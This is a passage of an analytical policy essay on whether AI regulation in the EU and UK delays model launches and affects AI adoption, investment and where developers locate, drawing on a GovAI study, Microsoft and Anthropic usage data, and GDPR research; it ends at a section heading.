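The number and length of launch delays depend on what the researcher counts. Suppose a model called Albatross comes in three sizes. Americans get the app and the API for all three on 1 March, while Europeans get the API that day and the app on 1 May. A researcher would record three delays of 61 days using the app's release dates, but none using the API's. A researcher who used the app's dates but counted the three sizes as one model family would record a single delay.

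An average delay in days also leaves out models that never arrive, so a developer could improve its average by withholding a late model. GovAI avoids this by using the share of releases that came late or not at all as its main figure. But in that share, a week's wait counts as much as a permanent absence, and a minor model counts as much as a flagship. GovAI therefore also checked whether each market had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

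The cause is harder to establish than the dates, because companies rarely publish their legal advice. Comparing countries and forms of release can narrow down the possibilities:

| Where a product is late or missing | Likelier causes |
|---|---|
| The EU and the UK, but not Canada or Australia | Data protection law, which the EU and the UK largely share |
| The EU, but not the UK | Stricter or slower enforcement of data protection law, the AI Act, or the Digital Markets Act (DMA) |
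| The consumer app, but not the API | Rules on consumers' data |
| Phones, but not computers made by the same company | The DMA, which covers only some of a company's products |
| Most countries outside the United States | Language, a shortage of chips, or US export rules |

These patterns are only a starting point, since a developer may have several reasons for the same delay.

### What GovAI found

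Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The EU's only wait for a top-ranked model was 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, and the UK had no such waits.

The percentages correspond to roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI counts 68 cases, so it apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both places. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Some of these judgements may be wrong, but regulation would still explain at least half the cases unless 23 or more of the 56 were wrong.

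The cases are not independent, because one decision by Meta to withhold a family of models may affect several of the 375 releases. As an illustration, if Meta made 75 of the releases, it would account for about 20 of the 41 late or missing releases in the EU and just over half of the difference between the EU and the UK. The EU rate for the other three developers would be about 7%. The 11% average is therefore a poor forecast of whether the next Claude or Gemini model will reach Europe late.

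Delays became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four developers delayed or withheld a public release in either market, although some gave models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests this happened because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models, and because the developers had turned from research organisations into businesses, with experienced legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere. Both changes happened over the same years, so the trend alone cannot show which mattered more.

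### Why training on personal data can delay a launch

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Two are realistic for training a language model. One is consent, which is hard to get from the millions of people whose words appear in the training data. The other is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without asking first if it passes a three-part test. The company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and people's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

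Regulators can reasonably disagree about the last part. Someone who posted holiday photographs on Facebook in 2009 probably did not expect the company to train an AI model on them. A regulator could decide that a clear notice and an easy way to object are enough, or that the company needs consent.

*AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) describes an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. Under the opinion, using a model may be unlawful if its developer trained it unlawfully on personal data. The exception is an anonymous model, where it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from the model or extract their data by asking it questions.

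A developer has a reason to settle questions about its training data before launch. Moving training to Texas would not help Meta, because the GDPR still protects its European users' data there. GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The same concern could explain why GovAI found greater barriers for images, audio and live video than for text, because a face or a voice usually identifies a person more directly than a sentence does. OpenAI's video generator Sora fits this pattern, since Fortune reported that it was unavailable in both the EU and the UK.

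### Why the AI Act does not explain most delays

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the study's 96 months, and the European Commission could not impose fines during those ten months. Only a large effect would have been visible in so short a period, so the finding does not rule out a smaller one. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

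A law can also delay a product before the law applies, if a company is preparing for it or does not understand it. OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT, came to the EU late in 2024. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked the delay to the AI Act, while Euronews suggested that the GDPR might be the reason. CEPA pointed to the AI Act's ban on recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, since a model that understands speech might also detect a speaker's mood.

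That ban did not apply until February 2025, and OpenAI launched the feature in the EU in October 2024. The AI Act therefore did not prohibit an earlier launch, though OpenAI's lawyers may still have wanted time to study it. Three informed observers gave different legal explanations for this one delay, so some of GovAI's 56 attributions are probably uncertain too. GovAI's finding that regulation mattered is more reliable than its attribution of delays to particular laws.

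### Enforcement in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK largely share data protection law, so comparing launch delays in the two can separate the effect of the law's wording from the effect of its enforcement. The best-documented example is Meta's plan to train its Llama models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

In May 2024, Meta told its users that it would use their posts going back to 2007 to train its AI unless they objected. It excluded private chats and relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis. On 6 June, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to 11 national regulators. On 14 June, Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main regulator in the EU. It also paused the plan in the UK.

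Meta announced on 13 September, 91 days after the pause, that it would go ahead in the UK. In the EU, the Irish regulator had asked the EDPB for an opinion, which did not arrive until 17 December. The opinion gave only a general framework and left each national regulator to judge particular models. Meta did not start training on Europeans' posts until late May 2025, more than eleven months after the pause.

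Arnal blames the EU's system of regulators for the difference. The UK has a single national data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Arnal counts 46 authorities across the European Economic Area (EEA) that could take different views, including 16 for the German states. The Irish authority also had a reason to consult other national regulators first, because they had repeatedly challenged its decisions. Regulators also treated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek inconsistently. Italy, which had earlier banned ChatGPT for a time, blocked DeepSeek, while France and Spain opened investigations.

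The UK's speed reflects concessions by Meta as well as a quicker regulator, which complicates the comparison. Meta had made it easier to object and given people more time to do so. Arnal notes in the article that the ICO gave no regulatory approval, despite writing in the abstract that the UK "swiftly determined" that Meta could train on the posts. Meta therefore accepted some legal risk, since the ICO could still have acted against it later.

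The EU also has the AI Act and the DMA, which do not apply in the UK, so data protection does not explain every difference in launch dates. A change to the GDPR would be a better test. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, by Markeviciute, reports that the European Parliament was considering amendments this summer to make data rules more workable for AI developers. If Arnal is right, rewording the rules will help much less than giving the EDPB the power to make quick decisions that bind every national regulator.

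### Meta's chatbot and multimodal models

Meta's chatbot reached users of WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram in the EU 18 months after its US launch, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. The chatbot launched in the UK in October 2024, a few weeks after Meta announced that it would resume training there. That timing suggests resolving the dispute with the ICO helped.

But Meta launched the chatbot in the EU in March 2025, about two months before it began training on Europeans' posts, so the launch did not depend on permission to use those posts. Meta may have been waiting for greater certainty about data protection law in general, or it may have changed its mind about how much risk to take.

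Meta also withheld its multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text, from the EU in 2024. CEPA reported that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". That explanation cites no law or regulator's decision, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Data protection is a plausible cause of Meta's decision, given the circumstances. Meta made the decision within weeks of the Irish regulator's intervention, and it continued to offer text-only Llama models in the EU. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, it could not recall every copy if a regulator later objected to the training data. Under the EDPB's opinion, a regulator may judge a model that the public can use differently from one that only employees can use.

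In April 2025, almost four months after the EDPB published its opinion, Meta released the Llama 4 series everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic. This supports Arnal's view that general guidance does not provide enough certainty, but it is also consistent with Meta wanting to keep up pressure for a change in the law.

### Apple Intelligence and Siri AI

Apple provides the clearest evidence about competition law, although it is not one of the developers in GovAI's study. The DMA requires the largest platforms to give rival companies access on equal terms. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would withhold three AI features from the EU because of uncertainty about the DMA, according to the German broadcaster DW.

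Apple Intelligence, Apple's package of AI features, launched in the United States in October 2024 and reached iPhones in the EU in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. It was available there earlier on Macs set to English.

The same thing happened with Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with this year's software. EU users would still get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on Apple Watches, because the watch version needs an iPhone that has Siri AI.

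This difference between devices is strong evidence that the DMA is the law that matters. Its rules for operating systems cover the software on Apple's phones and tablets, but not on its Macs or headset. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Siri AI on a Mac as much as on an iPhone, and German speakers need German-language support on both.

Apple and the European Commission disagree about who is responsible for the delay. Apple says the DMA would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without essential protections. It proposed an intermediary system to let rival assistants work safely, and wanted to launch Siri AI while phasing that system in over 18 months.

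Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". He described Apple's proposal as a request for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

Both accounts agree that Apple wanted to offer its own assistant before rivals had the same access, and that the Commission refused. The DMA allowed Siri AI, but only on a condition that Apple did not want to meet. Apple's security concern is reasonable, since attackers have tricked AI assistants into revealing private data. But attackers could also target Siri AI, so the concern does not by itself justify giving Apple's assistant access before its rivals.

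Apple also left China out of the launch, according to Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*. Стецюк, in *Apple відклала запуск Siri AI для iPhone та iPad у ЄС*, attributes this to China's own regulatory procedures, presumably the filing that Apple had completed for its AI service on tablets and laptops by early November. In the EU, Apple needs no such permission but must share access with competitors. A count of missing launches would treat China and the EU alike, although a faster regulator could solve the problem in China but not, on its own, in the EU.

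### Google's AI Overviews

Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and in the UK that August. CEPA reported that Google was extending them to more than 100 countries but not to the EU, and that American technology companies attributed such delays to the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act. The summaries reached the EU about nine months after the US launch, and in April 2025 they appeared in only eight member states, according to TechRepublic.

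Regulation could explain the gap between the UK and the EU. But all 27 member states have the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act, so these laws alone cannot explain why eight countries had the summaries and 19 did not. Language and national law are more likely reasons. Publishers' rights might also matter, because the summaries draw on news sites and may reduce visits to them.

AI Overviews is a search feature built on a model, so a study of model releases can miss this kind of delay. Google could offer the underlying model to European businesses while withholding the search feature from the public.

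### Whether companies delay launches to put pressure on regulators

According to CEPA, many European policymakers think companies hold back products to make a political point and undermine the rules. The companies say they are being prudent. In 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews that Europe was "a key region" and that the company was committed to working with European institutions.

The suspicion has continued with Siri AI. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held talks in June that were reported as "constructive" (Mendes, 2026, *Tim Cook and EU tech chief hold virtual meeting over Siri AI*). But in October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman described the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. He thought a wait of about five months was the best case (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

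Launch dates cannot show why a company delayed a product. Apple would withhold Siri AI exactly where the DMA applies whether it feared the law's effects or wanted to change the law. How much a company loses by waiting is better evidence of its motives. Most people who want an iPhone will probably buy one without the new Siri, so Apple loses little during a few months of negotiation, while opening its system to rivals could permanently remove an advantage. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it loses subscriptions for as long as its app is unavailable. Delaying a product to gain influence therefore makes more sense for a platform company than for one that mainly sells AI models.

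Meta's behaviour is harder to interpret. In September 2024, while withholding its multimodal models, it organised an open letter that called EU regulation inconsistent. More than 50 companies signed, but GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Meta also had the highest rate of delays in GovAI's study. It may have exaggerated its legal problems to support the campaign, or campaigned because it had the biggest problems. Its plan to train on two decades of social media posts gave it a problem that OpenAI and Anthropic did not have.

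Rules can delay a launch and still succeed. Věra Jourová, a European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that products might arrive "one, two months, half a year later" if people were better protected. The consumer organisation BEUC and noyb make a similar argument, according to TechRepublic. But a Meta executive quoted by Taylor Wessing said that European regulation can also slow the launch of "safety and integrity tools", which are meant to protect people.

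### What the study's design can miss

GovAI studied four large American developers. Its results may not apply to Mistral, which is based in France, to Chinese developers, or to small companies like the one behind Albatross, for which legal work is a larger share of costs. GovAI found no strong evidence that laws other than data protection law had delayed releases, but its sample left out Apple, the company with the clearest DMA problem.

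Launch delays are also hard to measure against the United States because all four developers are based there and would probably launch at home first even if every country had the same rules. Comparing the EU with the UK works better because both are foreign markets for these companies. A US baseline also hides delays that start with the US government. For example, if Europeans and Americans got the general release of GPT-5.6 on the same day after OpenAI's restricted launch, the launch gap would be zero even though both had waited.

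GovAI had to rely largely on public explanations of the delays. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it, while one that is short of chips, or whose product works badly in Polish, may prefer to say nothing. Public sources could therefore make regulation look like a bigger cause of delay than it is. But companies also sometimes delay a product after a private warning from a regulator, which would not appear in public sources.

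The choice of countries is the most important limitation for judging whether lighter rules attract launches. GovAI compares the EU and the UK with the United States, so its results cannot show whether Singapore, Kenya or the United Arab Emirates gets models sooner because its rules are lighter. A study that added Canada, Switzerland, Singapore, India and Brazil could separate the effect of rules from the effects of market size and language. If small countries with light rules often waited longer than the EU, lighter rules would matter less than market size.

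Such a study should also record missing features. CEPA reports, for example, that Meta left AI functions out of the smart glasses it sold in Europe.

### Launches since August 2026

GovAI's data end in May, before the Commission could fine developers under the AI Act. The delays and absences reported since August mostly involve assistants and agents, products that act on a user's behalf.

| Product | Situation in the EU | Other places affected | Reason given |
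|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Withheld from iPhones and iPads | China | The DMA, according to Apple |
| Google's Gemini Spark | Missing in September | The UK, Switzerland, Nigeria and the rest of the EEA | None |
| Meta's Muse agent | Arrived on 7 December, after a US launch in September | Meta launched it in Canada before the EU | None reported |
| Anthropic's most powerful model | Access reported in September, about three months late | Most organisations outside the United States | US security concerns for part of the period |

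Gemini Spark can use a person's browser, saved passwords and accounts to arrange a viewing or start booking a flight. Google extended it to more than 160 countries in July. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September it was still unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, and that Google had given no reason. Europeans pay the same prices for the same plans but don't get this feature.

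Constantin notes that the DMA will soon require Google to let rival assistants on Android phones match Spark's abilities. That could explain Spark's absence from the EU, but the DMA does not apply in the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria, which also lack Spark. An agent that reads private accounts raises obvious questions under the data protection laws in all of these places, but many of the countries that did get Spark have similar laws. The pattern therefore suggests that the AI Act is unlikely to be the main cause, but it does not show what the main cause is. Google's silence also makes it less likely that the company is withholding Spark to put pressure on Brussels, because a company that wanted to change a law would normally say which one.

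Giret (2026) reported in *Meta's New Muse AI Agent is Now Available in the EU* that Meta's Muse agent reached the EU on 7 December. The gap was between 68 and 97 days, depending on the exact September launch date. Canada also got the agent before the EU, according to Vegvari (2026) in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*. Meta may simply have introduced it one market at a time, starting with those nearby. The EU launch at least shows that Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice has not kept its newest products out.

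Meta's most capable model, Muse Wonder, came out in October through an API and a programming tool. Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that whether Meta publishes the weights will determine its duties under the AI Act. That is true only of a model below the systemic-risk level. If training Muse Wonder took more than 10^25 FLOP, as seems likely for a model that competes with ChatGPT and Claude, Meta would not qualify for the open-model exemption from the EU's documentation duties even if it published the weights.

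Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) appeared 93 days after the first release of the model, presumably Mythos. The US export order and Anthropic's later coordination with Washington explain at least part of the delay, so lighter European rules would probably have made little difference.

These cases cannot show whether the autumn's flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reached Europeans on the first day. To test the effect of the AI Act's fines, researchers would need to extend GovAI's data past August and record the app, API and agent versions separately. A new gap between the EU and the UK that affected both apps and APIs would be the strongest sign that the AI Act had begun to delay releases. A gap that affected only agents on phones would suggest that the DMA was the cause.

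## Whether lighter rules bring more use, investment or companies

Governments expect lighter rules to bring earlier launches. They may also hope that more of their people will use AI, that investors will fund local companies, or that a developer will move to their country.

### Use across countries

A release rule can reduce use by making models late, less capable or more expensive. Developers delayed or withheld only 11% of releases in the EU, and Europeans waited for a top-ranked model only once, so the effect on the total number of users is probably small.

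The broadest comparison is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It covers 147 economies and is based on anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's own products, adjusted for access to devices and for use on phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025).

The United States ranked 21st for generative AI use in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0% of working-age people using it, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The word "stalls" in the headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is accurate for the country's rank, but the US share of users rose by 1.7 percentage points in three months.

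| Country | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Rules on releasing frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% | Mainly strategies and guidance |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% | Voluntary testing guides |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% | The EU's AI Act |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% | Binding since January 2026, with fines on hold |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% | State laws, but no federal statute |
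| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% | Mainly guidance |

*La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA* (Rakt, 2026) gives the newer French figure, which puts France fourth. The Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) gives 73.3% for the Emirates, while IT之家 gives 70.1%, apparently the previous quarter's figure.

The two leaders have light rules, but so does Japan, which ranked 48th in the first quarter. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts eight EU members (Ireland, France, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Austria and Hungary) above the United States, and Denmark, Germany, Poland and Italy just below it. The AI Act and the GDPR apply in both Ireland, at 48.4%, and Italy, at 30.2%, yet the 18-point gap between them is larger than the gap between France and the United States.

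Growth rates are a slightly better test, because they remove whatever made a country a heavy or light user to begin with. Between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of users rose by an average of 2.8 points in the 12 EU members among Microsoft's top 25, compared with 3.0 points in the United States and 3.3 in the UK. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, so these figures don't cleanly compare growth before and after the rules. Still, the similar increases make it unlikely that EU users face a large, growing penalty.

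South Korea is a more striking case. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the share of people using AI there rose by almost ten percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The law is very unlikely to have caused this, since it covers few models and the growth began earlier, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. But the law, which is binding and gently enforced, clearly did not stop people from using AI.

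### Claude use and the reasons countries differ

Anthropic's *Economic Index* instead compares a country's use of Claude with its working-age population. A score of 3 means three times as much use as would be expected from its working-age population alone. The United States does better on this measure, ranking sixth with a score of 3.62, while Canada scores 2.91 and the UK 2.67, according to Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest*. Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea rank above the United States.

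None of those five is in the EU, which fits the argument for lighter rules better than Microsoft's ranking does. The Claude app's late arrival in Europe, in 2024, may partly explain this, because people who had already chosen ChatGPT had little reason to switch. But the index covers only Claude, so it is better evidence about Claude's popularity than about AI use in general. Its data is also from 2025, before South Korea's law applied.

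Income explains much of the pattern in both measures. In Anthropic's *Economic Research*, a country with 1% higher GDP per person has 0.7% higher Claude use on average. A country twice as rich would therefore have about 62% more use (2^0.7 = 1.62), whatever its rules. Anthropic found in January 2026 that income still explained differences between countries well, and Misra and colleagues also found a strong correlation with GDP. Rich countries also differ in other ways, such as having more office workers, so the 0.7% figure is an association and does not predict how use would change if a country became richer.

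AI use also depends on internet access. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the richer countries it groups as the Global North are online, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. Generative AI use was 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its new internet users used AI at the same rate as its current ones, its share would rise to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap without any change in regulation.

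Japan's share of AI users grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft attributes the growth partly to models' improvement in Japanese and partly to national policies, but does not separate their effects. GPT-3.5 scored about 50% on a general knowledge test in Japanese, 20 points below its English score. GPT-4o later scored about 80%, 9 points below its English score. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

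The effect of government programmes is the hardest to separate from that of regulation, because governments that want more AI often promote it and also keep their rules light. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use for the high rankings of the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain. Microsoft sells software and cloud services to governments, so it has an interest in this explanation. But the list includes some countries with strict rules and others with light ones, and a government can fund training without relaxing its safety tests.

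Microsoft's estimates have weak coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Someone who asks one question in a quarter counts as much as someone who works with an agent all day. Using an old model also counts as much as using a new one, so a country could rank high without much access to frontier models.

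### Italy's month without ChatGPT

A sudden restriction in one country allows a better test, because income and language stay the same from week to week. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to object to training and an age check.

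Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much Italian output changed beyond any change elsewhere. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered.

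People also got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches rose for tools that bypass censorship, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose as well. Some programmers may therefore have kept using ChatGPT, so the quick recovery does not show that they could do without it.

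The size of the drop is also doubtful. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky extended the data to more than 36,000 GitHub users. They found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier estimate of a 50% fall in output is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of another ban.

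Investors seem to have taken the ban seriously. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies that were more or less exposed to generative AI. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed companies did about 9% worse. That is a very large effect for four weeks without one product. Investors may have feared a longer ban or further restrictions, or other news may have affected the same companies.

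These studies measure the effect of losing a product that people already used in their work. A late launch doesn't disrupt existing work, so its immediate harm is probably smaller. Italians could also still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Three years later, Italy's share of AI users was within a percentage point of that of Germany, which never blocked ChatGPT, so there is no obvious sign of lasting damage.

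### Apps and venture funding after the GDPR

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, long enough ago for researchers to have studied its effects on investment and new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

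Many of the apps that left probably had few users, and some may have handled data carelessly, which the GDPR was meant to stop. The fall in new apps matters more because nobody can tell in advance which small app will succeed. Using a model of the app market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on how well the study separates the law's effects from those of other app store changes at the time.

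*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals in the EU and the United States before and after the privacy law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Together, these drops imply that young EU companies raised about half as much as they otherwise would have. Some of the decline was probably delay, since investors unsure about a new law can wait a few months. The comparison would also overstate the law's effect if American investment boomed for unrelated reasons.

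The GDPR also affected established companies. Two years after it took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms, according to *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). Storing less personal data was one of the law's aims, so only part of that reduction is a drawback.

Large suppliers may even have gained from the GDPR. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors shortly after the law took effect, and that Google's share of the remaining business grew. Frontier developers are more like Google than like a two-person app company, so the GDPR evidence is a reason to expect strict rules to hurt small local firms, but a weak reason to expect Google or OpenAI to avoid countries with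 such rules.

### Evidence on the AI Act

No study of similar quality seems to have measured the AI Act's effect on investment. The duties for general-purpose models have applied for only 16 months, and fines have been possible for four. Investors had also known about the proposal since 2021, so there is no clear "before" period for comparison, and the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would hide all but a large effect. The French developer Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began. This shows that a European developer can still raise money under the Act, but one company's funding does not show how the Act has affected investment overall.

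The Act's compute threshold could help test whether its duties are a heavy burden. If they are, developers should train unusually many models with just under 10^25 FLOP and unusually few with just over it, compared with the years before the Act. The test would work best for smaller developers, since frontier developers cannot compete with a model that small. Researchers would need their own estimates of training compute, because the Commission accepts a 30% error and developers near the threshold have a reason to estimate low.

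Until such studies exist, people tend to cite surveys. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes one by the App Association, a trade body. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, mainly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had made no such changes.

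The United States had no broad federal AI law, yet 44% of the American companies surveyed reported delays, so their answers probably reflected many kinds of regulation. At most, the 16-point difference reflects stricter European rules, and the GDPR could account for much of it. The survey also comes from the App Association, which opposes such rules. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of the group's funding, and Apple is in its own dispute with the EU over Siri AI.

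Even if the numbers are right, they cover small firms that mostly build products on other companies' models. A government worried about these firms could simplify their paperwork without changing the rules for the few companies that train frontier models.

### Where developers put their offices and computers

In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill with a "kill switch" requirement, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the warning.

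SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and no frontier developer seems to have left California because of it. Anthropic supported the bill. The closest thing to a departure is xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX moved its headquarters to Texas in 2024, before SB 53 existed, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave a California law about schools as the reason.

This is a weak test of the relocation argument, because SB 53 mostly requires documents that large developers were already publishing. A better test would compare California hiring by companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold, before and after the law took effect. If covered companies began hiring elsewhere while smaller ones did not, the law would be a likely cause.

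Companies open some offices where the talent is. OpenAI opened one in Zurich in late 2024 after hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind's office there. Computing clusters can be built elsewhere. xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, while its main engineering office was in Palo Alto. The Memphis site was attractive because it had an empty factory and could get power quickly, and California's SB 53 did not yet exist.

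The invented figures for Albatross illustrate why power and chips matter. Training costs $168 million in computing, so a site that is 5% cheaper saves $8.4 million. That is more than the $6 million the developer spends on complying with the rules in its large, strict market, which it would still have to spend if it moved the computers.

The United Arab Emirates looks like the best evidence that light rules attract investment, though it also offered energy, land and state-backed investors. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The project needed American permission to import the chips. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need a similar country with the same money and energy but stricter AI law, and there may not be one.

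The law did influence where OpenAI based itself within the EU's strict regime. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no main office in the EU, so any national data protection authority could act against it directly. It announced a Dublin office in September 2023, and in February 2024 its Irish company became legally responsible for European users' data. Under the GDPR, Ireland's regulator then normally takes the lead for the whole EU, though OpenAI must still meet all of the GDPR's duties. Regulation was probably not the only reason for choosing Dublin, which also offers English-speaking staff and low corporate tax.

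### Regulatory ambition and the size of the AI industry

Countries with ambitious AI rules often have little AI industry. Schwab and colleagues find that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the 20 jurisdictions they cover, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, still has no federal law on frontier AI releases. A critic of regulation could conclude that strict rules prevent an industry from growing.

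The dates do not fit that explanation well. In Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, the strict rules are still bills, so they cannot have caused the lack of a frontier developer, although the prospect of them might deter one in future. Europe was also behind before the AI Act. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect and ten years before the AI Act became law.

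A weak AI industry could also lead to strict rules, rather than result from them. A government with no frontier developer faces less domestic opposition to strict rules and has fewer jobs at risk. Schwab and colleagues describe such countries as governing models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. They also discuss the researcher Anton Leicht's argument that these countries suffer disruption from AI but get few of its gains. If Leicht is right, a weak industry gives a government more reason to regulate.

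There is direct evidence that a local industry can soften a government's position. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had both lobbied for lighter treatment. Companies' opposition also helped defeat SB 1047 in California.

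Other factors could explain both patterns. The US political system makes it difficult to pass any federal statute. The country also has deep capital markets, leading universities and a huge domestic market, which would help its AI companies under many different laws. Another country could choose not to pass a national AI law and still lack those advantages.

Schwab and colleagues chose only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, so all 20 have the same outcome however strict their rules. The sample therefore cannot show whether rules affect where frontier developers are based or the reverse. It does show that light rules are not enough to produce a frontier developer, since the UK, Japan and Singapore have no binding testing duty for developers and no frontier developer of their own. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere come close to qualifying, but published estimates put them below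 California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

China and California, where the industry is strongest, are the two exceptions to the pattern. China has several leading developers and a filing system that works much like approval. California has most of the leading American developers and passed the first frontier AI law in the United States. Both had large AI industries before they wrote their rules, so they do not show that a strict law is harmless to a country without one. A better test would compare countries with similar capital, power and research over several years, after only some of them adopted binding rules. South Korea and Japan are a possible pair, although Korea would first have to start imposing its fines.

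## Countries as testing grounds and the costs they bear

The country that gets a new product first is also the first to discover its faults, and other countries can learn from them. Both defenders and critics of light rules use this testing-ground argument.

### Two versions of the argument

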